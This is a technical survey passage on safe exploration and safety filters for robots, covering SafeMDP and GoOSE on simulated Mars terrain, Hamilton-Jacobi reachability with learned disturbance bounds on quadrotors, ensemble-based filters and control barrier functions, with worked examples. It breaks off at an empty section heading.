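In a simulation on 2 by 1 kilometres of real Martian terrain, a rover exploring without a safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater. With a safety level of 98%, the rover learned more than twice as much about the terrain as it did without the constraint, measured by the fall in the entropy of its height map. With a level of 70%, it learned about eleven times as much. Caution improved exploration here because a stuck rover learns almost nothing more. A planner that used the average probabilities without the penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one, even at 98%. Planning at the 98% level took about 6 seconds per step on a grid of only 5,000 squares, and the rover had to replan after every step.

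### How SafeMDP works

Turchetta and colleagues reduced this burden in 2016 by treating where the rover can go separately from what is safe. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the state each action leads to is known exactly, but it has to learn the margin g(s) of each state from noisy measurements.

Knowing the outcome of every action also makes safety easier to describe. Moldovan and Abbeel had shown that a list of safe states is not enough in general, because a slightly risky action may be acceptable once but not a hundred times. With known outcomes, repeating an action adds no risk, so the algorithm can work with sets of states.

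The rover starts in a set of states known to be safe, and it can travel between any two of them without leaving the set. A Gaussian process models the margin and gives each state s an interval from l(s) to u(s). After each measurement, the algorithm keeps only the overlap between the new interval and the earlier ones, so the intervals never widen and a certified state stays certified.

A new state s has to pass three tests:

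- **Safe:** the current set contains a state s' with l(s') − L·d(s, s') ≥ 0. Here d is the distance between the two states and L is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the margin can change.
- **Reachable:** one action takes the rover to s from the current set.
- **Able to return:** the rover can get from s back to the current set through states that all pass the safety test.

SafeMDP then measures only at "expanders", which are certified states where a measurement as high as the upper limit u(s) would make some new state pass the safety test. It skips the many certified states that lie far from the edge of the known region, because measuring them again would not extend it. The algorithm picks the expander with the widest interval, sends the rover there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates the Gaussian process. It stops when no expanders are left or when the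 widest interval among them is no larger than a chosen accuracy ε.

### Five cells worked by hand

Suppose a rover is exploring five cells in a row, A to E, one metre apart. The margin is the strength of the ground minus the strength the rover needs, and it changes by at most 0.5 per metre. The rover can move left or right, except from E back to D, because E lies below a ledge that the rover can drop down but cannot climb.

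To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each measurement is within 0.1 of the truth and gives information only about the cell where the rover takes it. (A Gaussian process would also narrow the intervals of nearby cells.) Unmeasured cells have an interval from −2 to 2, and the rover starts in A, which is known to be safe.

| Cell measured | Reading | Lower limit | Cells that pass the safety test | Cells the rover may enter |
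|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.1 | A, B, C | A, B |
| B | 1.0 | 0.9 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| D | 0.7 | 0.6 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D |

After the first reading, the margin is at least 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 at B and at least 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.1 at C, so both pass the safety test. The margin at D could be as low as −0.4, so D does not pass. Only B joins the set in this round, because C is two moves away and has to wait for the next. Measuring A again would not help certify D, because even if A's margin were at its upper limit of 1.3, the lower bound at D would be −0.2. The margin at B might be as high as 2, which would certify D, so the rover goes to B.

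The reading at B brings C into the set. Both B and C are now expanders, but B's interval is 0.2 wide and C's is 4, so the rover measures C next, and then D.

The reading at D shows that the margin at E is at least 0.1. The ground there would hold the rover, and E is one move away. But the rover could not get back up the ledge, so E fails the last test and the rover stays out. All five cells now pass the safety test, so no expanders remain and the search ends.

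### The theorem and its assumptions

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters a state with a negative margin. With the same probability, it needs only a finite number of measurements to certify every state that any algorithm could certify from the same start if it knew the margin to within ε. The theorem assumes that:

- there are finitely many states, and the rover knows the certain outcome of every action
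- the margin function has a norm below a known bound B, and the measurement noise is bounded and averages zero
- the margin function has a known Lipschitz constant L
- the rover starts in a safe set and can travel between any two states in it without leaving it.

The safety part of the proof is short. If every interval contains the true margin, then for a state s certified from s',

g(s) ≥ g(s') − L·d(s, s') ≥ l(s') − L·d(s, s') ≥ 0

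so s is safe, and the same reasoning applies each time the set grows. The return test provides a path from each new state to the previous set, from there to the one before, and eventually to the start. The rover can enter an unsafe state only if an interval misses the true margin, and δ limits the probability of this for all states and all times together. The risk therefore does not build up with the number of steps, as it would if each step had its own allowance.

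The claim of complete exploration depends on where the rover starts and on L. The rover will never reach a safe plain beyond a strip of unsafe ground. In the five-cell example, raising L from 0.5 to 1 would leave C at 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 after the reading at B, so the rover could go no further, even though the ground is the same.

### The rover on Mars

The researchers tested SafeMDP in simulation on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre cells. The rover could move up, down, left or right. Its specification allows slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25, which made the threshold for the height difference H(s) − H(s') −tan 25°, or −0.47 metres, per one-metre step. (Moldovan and Abbeel had taken a climbing limit of 5 degrees from the same specification, because the rover might slip on anything steeper.) Because the height difference describes a move rather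 than a single cell, the researchers added an extra state for each move.

The rover began on fairly flat ground, with a hill on one side that it could not climb and a crater below that it could enter but not leave. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move |
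| No return test | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety test | Crossed the edge of the crater and later attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |
| No preference for expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

The comparison is useful because three of the alternatives each lack one part of SafeMDP. Without the return test, the rover never tried to climb anything too steep but still got stuck. Without the safety test, every place it entered counted as one it could leave, because the model of its movements treated Mars as flat. The results of the last method suggest that choosing the most uncertain safe state is a poor strategy by itself, since much of what the rover learns does not help it reach new places.

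All of these results come from one site. The researchers also had to tune the Gaussian process, including its length scale of 14.5 metres, to make the exploration safe and reasonably fast. The operators of a real rover would have to choose these values before they knew the terrain.

### What the joint guarantee would cost

The rover in this experiment did not use the intervals from the theorem. SafeMDP's intervals extend √β standard deviations on either side of the mean, and the theorem requires

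β = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ)

where t is the number of measurements and γ is the information gain, a measure of how much t measurements can reveal about the function. Take t = 100 and δ = 0.05, and set γ to 1 for illustration. Then ln(2,000) is 7.6, its cube is 439, and β is about 132,000 unless B is very large. The intervals extend 363 standard deviations each way.

With intervals this wide, the rover could hardly move. On flat ground, the margin for a one-metre step is 0.47 metres. The noise in the difference between two measured heights has a standard deviation of 0.106 metres. If the rover relied only on measurements of the two cells, it would have to measure each about 6,800 times to bring 363 standard deviations of the estimated height difference within that margin. The actual number would be higher, because β grows with t.

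The experiment used β = 2, which gives intervals that extend about 1.4 standard deviations on each side of the estimate. One measurement of each cell is then enough, since 1.4 × 0.106 is only 0.15 metres. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, the true margin of any given move is below its lower limit about 8% of the time. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that they chose β for safety at each iteration, not over the whole run. They used the intervals directly to decide which moves were safe, and the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders.

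The rover still made no unsafe moves. Most of the ground it crossed was probably well within the limit, so a wrong interval there would have done no harm, and the gap between 25 and 30 degrees gave further protection. The experiment is good evidence that the tests and the choice of measurements work well together, but it does not confirm the theorem's guarantee, which applies only to much wider intervals.

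### Exploring towards a goal

SafeMDP is designed to map the whole safe region, even if the rover only needs to reach one place. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE, an algorithm that avoids this inefficiency. Another program, which can ignore safety, suggests a destination. If GoOSE has already certified the destination as safe, the rover may go there. Otherwise, GoOSE selects measurements inside the safe set that would help determine whether the destination is safe.

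GoOSE keeps two sets of states. The rover may travel only within the pessimistic set, which contains states that are safe even if each margin is at its lower limit. Its destinations must come from the optimistic set, which contains states that could still turn out to be safe. When measurements rule out a destination, or when the rover could never learn enough to certify it, the other program has to suggest a new one. GoOSE also repeats the three tests until the set stops growing, instead of adding one layer at a time. In the five-cell example, it would admit both B and C after the first reading.

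The researchers tested GoOSE on maps of 16 sites on Mars. It needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path, and its exploration cost was 12.7% of SafeMDP's. However, the rover learns less about the rest of the region, so a new destination may require more exploration. The limit on steepness applied equally in both directions, so a rover that could safely enter a place could also leave by the same route. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well GoOSE avoids traps.

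GoOSE still assumes known, certain transitions and a bounded norm. Its theorem uses a smaller multiplier,

√β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where σ limits the size of the noise. With B and σ both equal to 1 and the same γ and δ as before, √β is about 10. Even so, the experiments used a fixed β of 3, because the theoretical value made exploration less efficient.

### When the rover does not know where its actions lead

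*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that transitions are known. A robot on mud, for example, may be unable to predict how far a jump will take it. The method uses Lipschitz constants for the transitions themselves, so the same action taken from two nearby states must lead to similar places. A state counts as safe if the robot can get from it back to the initial safe set, so the method needs no separate margin function.

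One simulated robot jumps along a line with firm ground between −3 and 3 and increasingly deep mud on both sides. Moving the start of a jump by one unit changes the landing place by at most three units. Suppose the robot has jumped two units left from position 3 and landed at 1. The same jump from 3.2 must then land within 0.6 of position 1, where the ground is all firm, so 3.2 is safe. From position 4, the robot could land anywhere between −2 and 4, and part of that range is mud, so it needs more data before it can go to position 4.

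With each new jump, the algorithm narrows the range of possible landing places. Bıyık and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the next jump. Choosing the jump expected to add the most to the safe set immediately worked well at first. But in a second simulation, on hilly ground, the robot got stuck near one edge of the region and never properly explored the other side. Choosing the jump that would most reduce uncertainty about all future jumps eventually produced a larger safe set.

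Their guarantee is certain, with no failure probability δ, but only if the constants are correct, the transitions are deterministic and the robot observes exactly where it lands. The method also requires a lot of computation. Both simulations had a single position variable, and the researchers note that the number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of variables. The method would be impractical for a drone with a dozen variables without further approximations.

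### Random outcomes

A rover on ice may slide a different distance each time it moves, even when the probability of each distance is known. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to this case. Before the rover enters a state, it must have a guaranteed way back that stays within safe states despite the randomness, and the journey there must meet a similar condition. If a move to the right in the five-cell example sometimes carries the rover two cells instead of one, the rover is no longer allowed to move right from C, because it could slide over the ledge to E.

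This restriction comes from allowing random outcomes, since one dangerous outcome can rule out an action that is almost always harmless. Shinde and colleagues still assume that the transition probabilities are known. For continuous states, they relax the method to keep it fast enough. They tested it in simulation and demonstrated it on a real robot arm handling unknown objects.

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) drops the assumption of known probabilities as well. Its algorithm explores a family of control programs, beginning with at least one known to be safe. It runs each chosen program many times and records how often the system is inside the safe region at each moment and how often it finishes somewhere from which it can restart. It then uses these records to predict both probabilities for similar programs. Among the programs whose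 lower confidence limits meet the required probabilities, it tries the most uncertain one next. The requirement to finish where the system can restart replaces the requirement that it be able to return.

This flexibility requires a lot of data. For a sufficiently smooth system, the theorem allows the algorithm to test N programs if it runs each one about N³ times, ignoring constants and logarithms. That means about 1,000 runs each for 10 programs and a million each for 100. The algorithm also needs upper bounds on the norms of the two probability functions, which are as hard to know in practice as the norm of a margin function.

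The definition of safety also applies to each moment separately, not to whole runs. A program counts as 90% safe if, at every moment, at least 90% of its runs are inside the safe region. If a different 10% were outside at each of ten moments, every run would leave the region at some point. An engineer who needs whole runs to stay inside the region would need a stricter definition.

In a simulated test with a 90% requirement, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities was 0.70, compared with 0.002 when the algorithm could explore without restrictions. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. The cautious algorithm had tried only a small part of the range of programs, and this kind of model predicts values near zero far from its data. Most of the large errors therefore probably come from safe programs that the model predicts to be unsafe, which limits what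 the system can do but does not endanger it.

### Cheaper and wider exploration

The recent paper *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* applies the same idea without a grid, using a faster approximation of a Gaussian process in a model predictive controller. To explore, the controller chooses the planned path with the largest total standard deviation, subject to limits on states and actions and a safety condition on the final state. Like SafeMDP's return test, this final condition stops the controller from choosing an informative path that ends in a trap.

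*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps the grid and the known transitions but replaces the Gaussian process. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates a cell's margin as a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ. A new measurement changes the stored totals only for nearby cells, so the update time doesn't grow with the number of measurements. The algorithm needs a Lipschitz constant but no explicit bound on the norm.

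If all N measurements within λ have equal weight, the error is at most

Lλ + (σ/N)√(1 + N) · √(2 ln(2|S|√(1 + N)/δ))

where |S| is the number of cells. The second term shrinks as data arrive. The first does not, because the margin at a point λ away can differ by as much as Lλ, however many measurements the rover takes there.

Suppose the margin changes by at most 0.2 per metre, λ is 2 metres, σ is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and there are 10,000 cells. After 100 nearby measurements, the bound is 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46. With the same noise, SafeMDP's theoretical interval after 100 measurements at a single point would be about ±3.6, even with γ fixed at 1 and a prior standard deviation of 1. Using the newer bound, a rover could certify ground with a margin of 0.6 as safe, but it could never certify ground with a margin of 0.3 without reducing λ, which would leave fewer measurements for each estimate.

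Murali and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial grids and Martian terrain. They report that it found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, in a fraction of the time and without any violations. The algorithm needs the value of L in advance. If the ground changes faster than L allows, for example at the edge of a hidden pit, the algorithm may certify an unsafe cell.

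## Computing safe sets by reachability and revising them during operation

A falling drone can't stop while its controller plans, as a rover on a safe square can, so the controller needs a precomputed set of the height and speed combinations from which the drone can still recover. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes this safe set from a dynamics model and a disturbance bound. If the bound comes from data, the controller can revise the safe set during operation, but it also has to detect when the bound is wrong.

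### A game between controller and disturbance

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the calculation as a game between two players. The controller picks actions to keep the system out of the failure set, and the disturbance picks values within its bound to push the system in. In the paper's example of two aircraft, the failure set contains the states in which the aircraft are within five miles of each other, and the second aircraft's steering is the disturbance. A controller that can cope with the worst possible sequence of disturbances can cope with all the others, so the calculation treats the disturbance as an opponent even though neither the second pilot nor a gust of wind is trying to cause a collision.

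The game gives the disturbance a small advantage. At each moment it can respond to the controller's present action, although not to future ones.

The outcome of the game is the smallest margin that the system ever reaches. The value function V(x) is this outcome when both players do as well as possible from state x. If V(x) is zero or more, the controller can meet the safety criterion for all future time, so the safe set contains exactly the states with V(x) ≥ 0. In discrete time, V satisfies

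V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

where g is the margin function. The smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest margin from the next state on, whichever is lower.

In continuous time this recursion becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs partial differential equation. The best action at each state is then the one that makes V rise fastest, or fall most slowly, under the worst disturbance.

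### A braking problem worked by hand

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall, and its margin is its distance from the wall in metres. Once a second, the controller chooses to coast or brake. Braking for a second slows the car by 6 m/s on dry road but only 3 m/s on a wet patch, and the disturbance determines whether the road is dry or wet.

A stationary car stays where it is, so its value is its distance x from the wall. The values for higher speeds can then be computed one speed at a time.

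| Speed | Worst result of braking for one second | Value at distance x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | Stays where it is | x |
| 3 m/s | Travels 1.5 m and stops | x − 1.5 |
| 6 m/s | Travels 4.5 m and slows to 3 m/s | x − 6 |
| 9 m/s | Travels 7.5 m and slows to 6 m/s | x − 13.5 |

A car is 20 metres from the wall and approaching it at 9 m/s. If it coasts, it will next be 11 metres away at the same speed, where the value is −2.5. If it brakes, it will be 14 metres away at 3 m/s on dry road, where the value is 12.5, or 12.5 metres away at 6 m/s on wet road, where the value is 6.5. The controller has to plan for wet road, so braking has a value of 6.5, which is better than coasting. V is the smaller of that value and the present margin of 20, so V is 6.5.

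At 10 metres and 9 m/s, the margin is still 10 but the value is −3.5, so the car is already outside the safe set.

A safety filter can let the main controller do anything while V is positive and take over when V reaches zero. This works if the filter checks continuously. With one check per second, it would act too late here, because one second of coasting takes V from 6.5 to −2.5. Such a filter must either check V at the next state before allowing an action or take over at a threshold above zero.

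### Learning the disturbance bound

The braking example assumed that the designer knew how weak the brakes could be. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, learned the bound from data instead. (The journal version appeared in 2019.)

Their dynamics model has a known part and an unknown disturbance d(x), which depends on the state but is not random. Subtracting the known part's prediction from the measured acceleration gives a noisy measurement of d. A Gaussian process fitted to these measurements then provides a mean and a standard deviation at every state, and the disturbance bound is

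mean ± z × standard deviation

where z = 1.96 gives a 95% interval. The program calculates this interval at each point on a grid of states and solves the game. It stores the values and the best safe actions in a table, so the filter can look them up quickly during flight.

A learning algorithm controls the machine as long as V(x) is positive. At the edge of the safe set, the filter applies the action that increases V the most. A smaller correction would be enough if the bound were certain to be correct. Fisac and colleagues chose the stronger one because the bound might be wrong, and a higher V leaves more room for error.

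### When observations contradict the bound

Recomputing the safe set can take seconds or minutes, and a drone can crash in less time. Fisac and colleagues therefore added online validation, a faster check that runs between recomputations.

As measurements arrive, the program updates the Gaussian process and calculates the local safety confidence, which is the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies inside the interval used to compute the safe set. Suppose the original mean was zero and the standard deviation was 0.5 m/s², so the interval was ±0.98 m/s². If new measurements move the mean to 0.8 m/s² and leave the standard deviation unchanged, the probability that the old interval contains the disturbance falls from 95% to 64%.

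If the designer set the threshold at 80%, the filter now takes over, even if V(x) is well above zero. The learning algorithm regains control once confidence recovers, for example when the machine moves to a region where the old bound agrees with the measurements. A threshold close to 95% makes the filter intervene after small deviations, while a low one lets the machine go further into a region where the bound may be wrong.

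The check detects problems mainly through changes in the mean, because a surprising measurement does not widen a Gaussian process's interval while the kernel settings are fixed. The program refits those settings only when it recomputes the safe set.

### What the 95% refers to

When the program computes the safe set, the Gaussian process gives a 95% probability that the disturbance at any one state is within its interval. This is not the probability that the machine stays safe, or that the bound is correct everywhere. If the disturbances at 20 states were independent, the probability that all 20 were within their intervals would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Nearby states usually have similar disturbances, so the actual probability would be higher, but it could still be well below 95%.

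A local confidence of 80% means that the safe action has at least an 80% probability of keeping V from falling at that moment. It does not guarantee anything about the rest of the flight.

Fisac and colleagues also derived a guarantee for all future time that does not require the bound to be correct everywhere. A system that starts at a state with V = 6.5 must pass through every value between 6.5 and 0 before V becomes negative. If the bound is correct at every state where V = 5, the safe policy can stop the system from crossing that level, however wrong the bound is elsewhere. The same is true of any other level between 0 and 6.5.

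The global safety confidence is the probability that at least one such level exists. If the filter takes over when this probability falls to 90%, the system has at least a 90% chance of staying safe from that point on. But calculating the global confidence requires the joint probability that the bound holds at every state on a level. The available numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at once, so the experiments used the local confidence and lacked the stronger guarantee. Both probabilities also depend on the Gaussian process describing the disturbance well, including how smoothly it varies.

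### Learning to fly near the ground

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on quadrotors, drones with four rotors. An onboard controller kept the drones level, so the safety calculation needed only height and vertical speed. To be safe, a drone had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted how strongly the motors responded to errors in height and speed.

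In the first experiment, the drone had to switch repeatedly between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres. The filter assumed a disturbance of up to ±1.5 m/s² at every state and did not update or validate this bound. The bound matters near the floor because it increases the distance the filter must allow for stopping a fall. For example, if full thrust slows a fall by 5 m/s² in the model, a drone falling at 2 m/s would need 0.40 metres to stop. The worst-case disturbance reduces that deceleration to 3.5 m/s², so the filter must allow 0.57 metres.

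The drone started in mid-air with all of the learning algorithm's settings at zero, so it immediately went into free fall. The filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. For a while the drone stayed near the edge of the safe set, with control switching between the filter and the learned controller. After about 40 seconds the learned controller managed to climb, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the target heights. The filter then intervened only during fast descents, and the drone did not crash at any point.

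The safety filter slowed learning at first. The algorithm learned from the results of its own commands, but the filter often replaced them, so the resulting observations contained little information about how the learned controller would have performed.

### When a little data makes the bound worse

In the second experiment, the drone started with the same ±1.5 m/s² bound and a hand-tuned controller but updated the bound as it flew. After 10 seconds of flight, the program fitted a Gaussian process, calculated 95% intervals and solved the game again, which took about 2 seconds. The new safe set was much larger than the first, but it was too large because the intervals, based on only 10 seconds of data, were too narrow in some places.

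The drone soon measured disturbances close to the edges of the new intervals. Its local confidence fell, and the filter repeatedly kept it from descending to the lower target. After 20 seconds of data, the program computed a third safe set, between the first two in size. The drone could then follow the target again, and the filter no longer intervened because of low confidence.

This test is useful because the method recovered from an error it had introduced. The learned bound was less reliable than the engineers' initial guess, and the filter detected this before the drone hit the floor. The method could not have recovered if it could only enlarge the safe set.

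### An unexpected fan

The third experiment used a lighter drone with a fixed bound of ±2 m/s², which easily covered the model's usual errors. About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor. It blew sideways and slightly upwards at the drone, so its effect was stronger at lower heights. The onboard controller used more of the motors' power to keep the drone level and in place, which disturbed its vertical motion.

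The drone hit the ground repeatedly without online validation. When validation was used, the filter detected that measurements near the floor were inconsistent with the bound and kept the drone away from that region for the rest of the flight.

The published comparison covers only two flights, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it does. The fan was also a favourable case, because its effect grew as the drone descended, so the first signs of trouble appeared while there was still room to climb. A sudden downdraught just above the floor might leave no time to react.

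The Gaussian process also assumes that the disturbance at a given state is always the same, which stopped being true when the fan came on. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input, so that old measurements count for less.

### Cost in higher dimensions

The 2-second calculation was possible because the model had only two state variables. If each variable needs 100 grid points, every extra variable multiplies the work by at least 100. At the same speed per grid point, the calculation would take over five hours with four variables and more than six years with six. A full model of a quadrotor has twelve variables, for its position, its orientation and their rates of change.

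Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, report that people have used grid methods in practice for systems with at most six variables. Engineers can split some larger systems into parts and solve them separately, depending on how the variables affect one another. Bansal and colleagues describe this for a quadrotor model with ten variables. Barrier functions avoid solving the game on a grid, but engineers have to find a suitable function first.

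### Learning the value function

A neural network can approximate V without storing its value at every grid point. Reinforcement learning can train the network from simulated or recorded transitions, but the recursion needs a small change first, because repeated updates may never correct a bad initial guess. For example, a stationary car 10 metres from a wall can stay where it is, so the original recursion reduces to V = min{10, V}, which every number up to 10 satisfies.

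Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, use a version with a discount factor γ. Without the disturbance, it is

V(x) = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

With γ = 0.9, the equation for the stationary car becomes V = 1 + 0.9 min{10, V}, and its only solution is V = 10. Repeated updates from any initial guess converge to it.

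Discounting also makes distant failures count for less. Suppose the margin is 10 now, stays there for the next nine steps, and then unavoidably falls to −1. The true value is −1, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted value is about +0.05, so the state looks safe. A γ closer to 1 reduces this error but makes the updates converge more slowly.

Shih and colleagues combined the method with online updates. They train a safety policy in simulation for many possible values of the robot's mass and other properties. During operation, the robot estimates these properties and simulates the safety policy from its present state, using a range of values that are still plausible. If the simulations keep a large enough margin, the task controller can act; otherwise, the safety policy takes over. The robot can therefore revise its judgement of whether a state is safe without solving the game again. They tested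 this on a simulated quadrotor with eight variables and a simulated robot arm with six. The simulations cover only a limited time ahead, and the safety policy is itself an approximation.

A table of the main methods in the survey by Ganai and colleagues shows that learned value functions have worked with as many as 112 variables, most of them laser distance readings. But many of these methods assume no disturbance, and no method in the table that plans for a worst-case disturbance handles more than ten variables. Learning has made larger systems manageable partly by leaving out the worst-case disturbance, which also removes the protection against errors in the dynamics model. Other researchers have used similar recursions on states that a world model extracts from camera images.

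### Using an ensemble as the disturbance bound

Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, kept the worst-case opponent but replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks. Their bound extends three standard deviations either side of the mean of the networks' predictions. It also depends on the action, unlike the bound Fisac and colleagues used. This matters for a car whose brakes may be 10% weaker than expected, because the error affects the car only when it brakes.

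In a simulation, a pendulum had to stay within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds. With 300 training samples, the safe set computed from the average prediction alone included unsafe states. The set computed from the ensemble bound lay entirely within the true safe set. Split conformal prediction with 95% coverage gave an interval that was the same at every state and so wide that no state counted as safe.

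They then tested a small wheeled robot carrying a load, using a model with four variables. The controller based on the average prediction left the permitted area from both of its starting states. The controller that allowed for the ensemble's disagreement stayed inside from two nearby starting states. These few runs suggest that the bound helped, but the guarantee holds only if the real errors stay within that bound. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ensemble disagreement may not reflect the real errors accurately and that their method does not scale well to more variables.

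### Keeping the filter where the model is certain

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that uses disagreement to identify uncertain regions and treats them as failures, instead of giving an opponent a wider range of disturbances.

An ensemble of seven networks predicts the next state. The prediction for a state-action pair counts as sufficiently certain if its epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold. The filter learns entirely from runs simulated with this ensemble. It gets a reward of 1 for each step in which the state is safe and the prediction is sufficiently certain. If either condition fails, it gets a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) and the simulated run ends. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100.

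If the run fails after T steps, the total discounted reward is

(1 − 2γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

This value is −100 for an immediate failure, about 0 for a failure after 69 steps, and close to 100 if failure is very far away. It therefore measures time to failure rather than the smallest margin, and it averages over the model's random outcomes instead of assuming the worst one.

At each state, the filter sets a boundary between permitted and forbidden actions and replaces any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. For a cart that can push itself left or right with a force between −1 and 1, the filter might allow only forces of 0.5 or more. Training penalizes strict boundaries, which stops the filter from restricting actions unnecessarily.

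The program then trains a controller with this filter applied to its actions, partly in the model and partly in the real environment. It adds the real transitions to the data and retrains the ensemble, filter and controller. As the ensemble's predictions become certain for more states, the filter allows more actions.

### Results and the cost of the initial data

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in two simulated environments, with ten runs in each. In the first, a cart with a pole balanced on it had to reach a position 4.1 units from the centre of a track that ended at 4.8, without tilting the pole more than about 24 degrees. In the second, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and 6 action variables had to keep its height and body angle within limits.

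The method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the three it was compared with, and it failed at most once in each run with the cart. It performed better than the other two safe learning methods on the cart task and about as well as the better of them on the walker task. A method with no safety mechanism performed better on both tasks but failed far more often.

The researchers also checked whether the ensemble was accurate where it was certain. They compared its predictions with the true next states for the first five models in one cart run, on two grids of 81 by 81 states with 32 actions at each. Every prediction in the certain region had an error below 0.01, and many accurate predictions lay outside it, so the threshold was cautious. The result supports the method for the cart, but the check covers only single steps. They report no such check for the walker.

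The failure counts exclude the initial data that Dyna-SAuR needed before safe learning could begin. Eisele and colleagues collected this data without safety constraints, using 30,000 interactions with the cart and 4,000,000 with the walker. The comparison is fair because the other methods had the same number of uncounted interactions. But someone with a real walking robot would need four million recorded steps from another source, such as a controller that already walks safely. The walker requires so many because the filter needs data on the effects of a wide range of actions at each state, and each action combines six variables. The walker's performance also stopped improving early, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of expanding the certain region in so many dimensions.

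Training one filter took about 40 minutes for the cart and 7 hours for the walker, so the method cannot revise its filter mid-flight the way the quadrotor did. The networks' disagreement depends only on the state and the action, so switching on a fan would not change it, and the filter would continue to treat the air near the floor as familiar until the program retrained the networks. A check that compares each prediction with the next measurement, as in the quadrotor experiments, could detect the fan's effect much sooner.

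## Lyapunov and barrier-function controllers with Bayesian models of the dynamics

Reachability calculations take too long for systems with many variables. A barrier function replaces them with a test of the current state and action, which a processor can run in milliseconds. The test uses a model of the dynamics to predict how fast the safety margin will change, so an error in the model can let an unsafe action pass. Researchers have used Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks to account for such errors.

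### The barrier condition

Let g be the margin function, and suppose that the dynamics have the form

dx/dt = f(x) + G(x)u

where f describes how the state changes without any action and G how strongly the action u affects it. By the chain rule, the margin then changes at the rate

dg/dt = ∇g·f(x) + ∇g·G(x)u

where ∇g lists the slopes of g in each state variable. The barrier condition limits how fast the margin can fall:

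dg/dt ≥ −αg

The designer chooses the constant α > 0. A margin that always falls at the fastest permitted rate follows g(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. A system that starts with a positive margin and always satisfies the condition therefore never breaks the criterion. The margin function is a control barrier function if every state has at least one available action that satisfies the condition.

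A safety filter can now look for the action closest to the proposed one, u₀:

minimize |u − u₀|² subject to ∇g·f(x) + ∇g·G(x)u ≥ −αg(x)

This is a quadratic program, a squared objective with constraints that are linear in u, and standard software solves it very quickly.

For example, suppose a small robot rolls towards a wall and must stay at least 0.5 metres away from it. The controller sets the approach speed v directly. The margin is g = x − 0.5, where x is the distance to the wall, so dg/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ αg. With α = 1 per second and the robot 2.5 metres from the wall, the limit is 2 m/s. The filter reduces a proposed speed of 3 m/s to 2 m/s and leaves a proposed speed of 1 m/s unchanged.

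Suppose the floor may slope, so that the real approach speed is v + d, where d is the unknown effect of the slope. A Gaussian process estimates d at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. If the designer allows for two standard deviations, the condition becomes v + 0.4 ≤ αg, and the speed limit falls from 2 to 1.6 m/s. If more data cut the standard deviation to 0.05 m/s, the limit would rise to 1.9 m/s. With a margin of 0.3 metres and the original uncertainty, the limit is −0.1 m/s, so the robot has to back away even though it still meets the criterion.

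A real filter also recalculates at intervals and holds its action in between. In *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020) calculate how long the controller can hold each action while the condition remains satisfied with a chosen probability.

### Controlling acceleration instead of speed

A car's controller sets acceleration, which does not appear in dg/dt when g is a distance. The usual solution is to define a second margin, g₂ = dg/dt + αg, and apply a barrier condition to it. If g₂ never becomes negative, the original barrier condition on g holds.

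For a car approaching an obstacle, g₂ = αg − v. Staying exactly at g₂ = 0 means slowing in proportion to the remaining distance, which takes a deceleration of αv, highest at the start. If the brakes can slow the car by at most 6 m/s² and it is travelling at 17.3 m/s, α can be at most 0.35 per second, so the car needs a margin of 50 metres, although full braking would stop it in 25 metres. The barrier is simple to compute, but it rules out many states from which the car could have stopped. A margin function that subtracts the braking distance would keep these states, but such a function can be hard to find for more complicated machines.

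### Reaching a target

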